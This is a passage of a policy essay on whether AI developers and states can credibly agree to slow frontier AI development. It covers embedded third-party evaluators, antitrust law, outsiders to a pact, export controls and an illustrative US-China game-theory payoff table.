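Two companies had made such arrangements by the end of November 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from the nonprofit METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization publishes independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them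 to delay publication.

With these arrangements, rivals could learn of a breach within a few weeks instead of many months. Faster detection matters little for a patient firm in the two-firm example, but in an AI race it could decide whether a pact holds, because retaliation has to take effect before somebody wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, firms that can see each other stop are far better placed to avoid disaster. A right to delay publication would slow detection, so a pact would need to limit that right, or at least give evaluators a way to tell the other members immediately that a company had broken the rules.

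Evaluators would also have to answer the same questions at every company. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their terms separately, and a report on the quality of a company's safety work may not show how fast the company is moving. Having METR at both companies could make comparison easier, but its staff can examine only the projects they know about. A developer could rent computing power elsewhere or run a secret project through another company.

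An evaluator who finds a breach can report it but can't fine anyone. Any punishment has to come from a government, customers or rivals that speed up again. A company could ask its evaluators to leave, at least while the arrangement is voluntary. But its rivals would probably hear of it and suspect a breach, so the arrangement makes it harder to cheat secretly, even if it can't prevent cheating.

### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

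Competitors that agree to produce less usually break the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule, with an exception for some agreements that benefit consumers. A promise among AI companies to train or release models more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Shared safety tests should be easier to defend than a shared limit on speed, because a company that passes the tests can still compete as hard as it likes.

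Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. If the seven firms in the automation example agreed to stop at 35% automation, their prices would be about 6% higher than at 65%, assuming the same outside spending as before. That would hurt customers from outside the sector. Companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. And price-fixing cartels rely on the same tools that hold a good pact together, such as close monitoring and quick retaliation.

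Legislation avoids much of this problem. US companies can lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, even where they couldn't lawfully agree among themselves to slow down. A law can also bind a domestic developer that refuses to join an agreement, and impose fines for breaches, so the other companies don't have to start racing again to punish a violator.

In his second essay, Amodei listed five elements for such a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving its successors, and a broader requirement to pace development. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, he added that states should generally be free to set stricter rules and that companies that complied should still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Keeping liability would give companies a reason to take precautions that lawmakers had not thought of.

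The Trump administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A government that doesn't want to regulate could still help by stating which safety agreements it would not prosecute. This would remove a legal obstacle but would not stop a company from breaking the agreement.

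### Developers outside the pact

American law doesn't reach developers in China, and US companies fear that slowing down would give Chinese competitors the lead. How soon that would happen depends on the size of the lead and how much each side slows down. If the pact's members are six months ahead and drop to half speed while an outsider continues at full speed, the outsider catches up in a year. But followers learn partly by copying the leaders. If the outsider slows to three-quarters speed because it has less to copy, catching up takes two years.

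This suggests that a pact among the leaders can slow development only for a limited time. The delay is more useful if the main danger comes from the most advanced systems and researchers use the time to learn how to control them. The researchers could then publish what they learned, and outsiders might adopt it before their own systems became as capable. Once the outsiders caught up, the members would have to bring them into the pact, speed up again or accept falling behind.

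Amodei would lengthen the lead by keeping controls on chip exports. He backs three bills to restrain China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), and Mowshowitz supports them too. Having fewer chips would slow AI training in a country outside the pact. But its government might also conclude that the pact's real purpose was to keep it behind, which would make a later agreement harder to reach.

A developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can join a pact and delay its next release, but it can't recall models it has already released. It also can't make users wait 14 days before they use a model to build a better one, or require them to admit evaluators. A pact would therefore have to apply before release and include tests of what people could do with a model after removing its safeguards. If one capable developer refused and published its model, people everywhere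 could use it, including in countries that had joined.

In the automation example, an outsider only costs the members money. An outsider in an AI race could cause a catastrophe that harms the members too, so they have more reason to pay it to join, to share safety research with it, or to offer it access to their models. But an overly generous offer would encourage other developers to stay out and wait to be paid.

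### Would restraint be rational for the United States and China?

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, instead starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation gives the two countries the highest economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

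The disagreement is about what a state expects to get by racing alone. If a lead in AI brings growth and military power that outweigh the added danger, the state will race even if it is sure its rival won't. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if racing alone is worse than restraint, either because a catastrophe would hurt the winner too or because the lead is worth less than it seems.

An example with invented numbers shows how the game changes. Leading is worth 30 to a state, falling behind is worth −30, and each state gets 0 if both hold back. The chance of a catastrophe that harms both is 15% if one state races and 20% if both do.

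| Loss to each state from a catastrophe | Races alone | Holds back while the rival races | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +15 | −45 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 300 | −15 | −75 | −60 | Coordination game |
| 800 | −90 | −150 | −160 | Holding back is the dominant strategy |

At a loss of 800, neither state needs to trust the other, because racing is the worse choice whatever the rival does. At 300, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, so inspections that raised its confidence could be enough. At 100, inspections alone would fail, because each state would want to race even after confirming that the other had stopped. An agreement would also need a penalty for racing.

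In Root's extensions, powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse, but adding the accumulated risks of misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation. Repeated play helped the two firms because their payoffs are the same every year, so the threat of retaliation works. But if a state that gets ahead this year is also stronger next year, its rival may never be able to retaliate effectively, and both have more reason to move early.

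Those who doubt that an agreement would hold usually assume that being left behind is the worst outcome. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, and his September essay stressed how hard compliance would be to verify. In the table, a state always does worse if it holds back while its rival cheats than if both hold back, and at 100 or 300 it would have done better to race. The more harm a state thinks a secret program could do before anyone found it, the more confident it needs to be that its rival will comply.

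Verification between states would be harder than between companies. Large data centers use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide, but an observer outside the building can't tell whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with the access that METR has at Anthropic could tell, but they might also learn military and commercial secrets, so rival governments are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors. Possible compromises include inspectors from neutral countries and equipment that records how much computing a chip has done without revealing the data. No court could punish a breach, so each state would have to rely on its own ability to respond.

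The two governments also have to agree on how dangerous AI is. If the United States put the loss from a catastrophe at 300 and China put it at 100, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then do better to race too. In September 2026, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reports of serious accidents could bring the two estimates closer together, though a hotline doesn't limit what either country builds.
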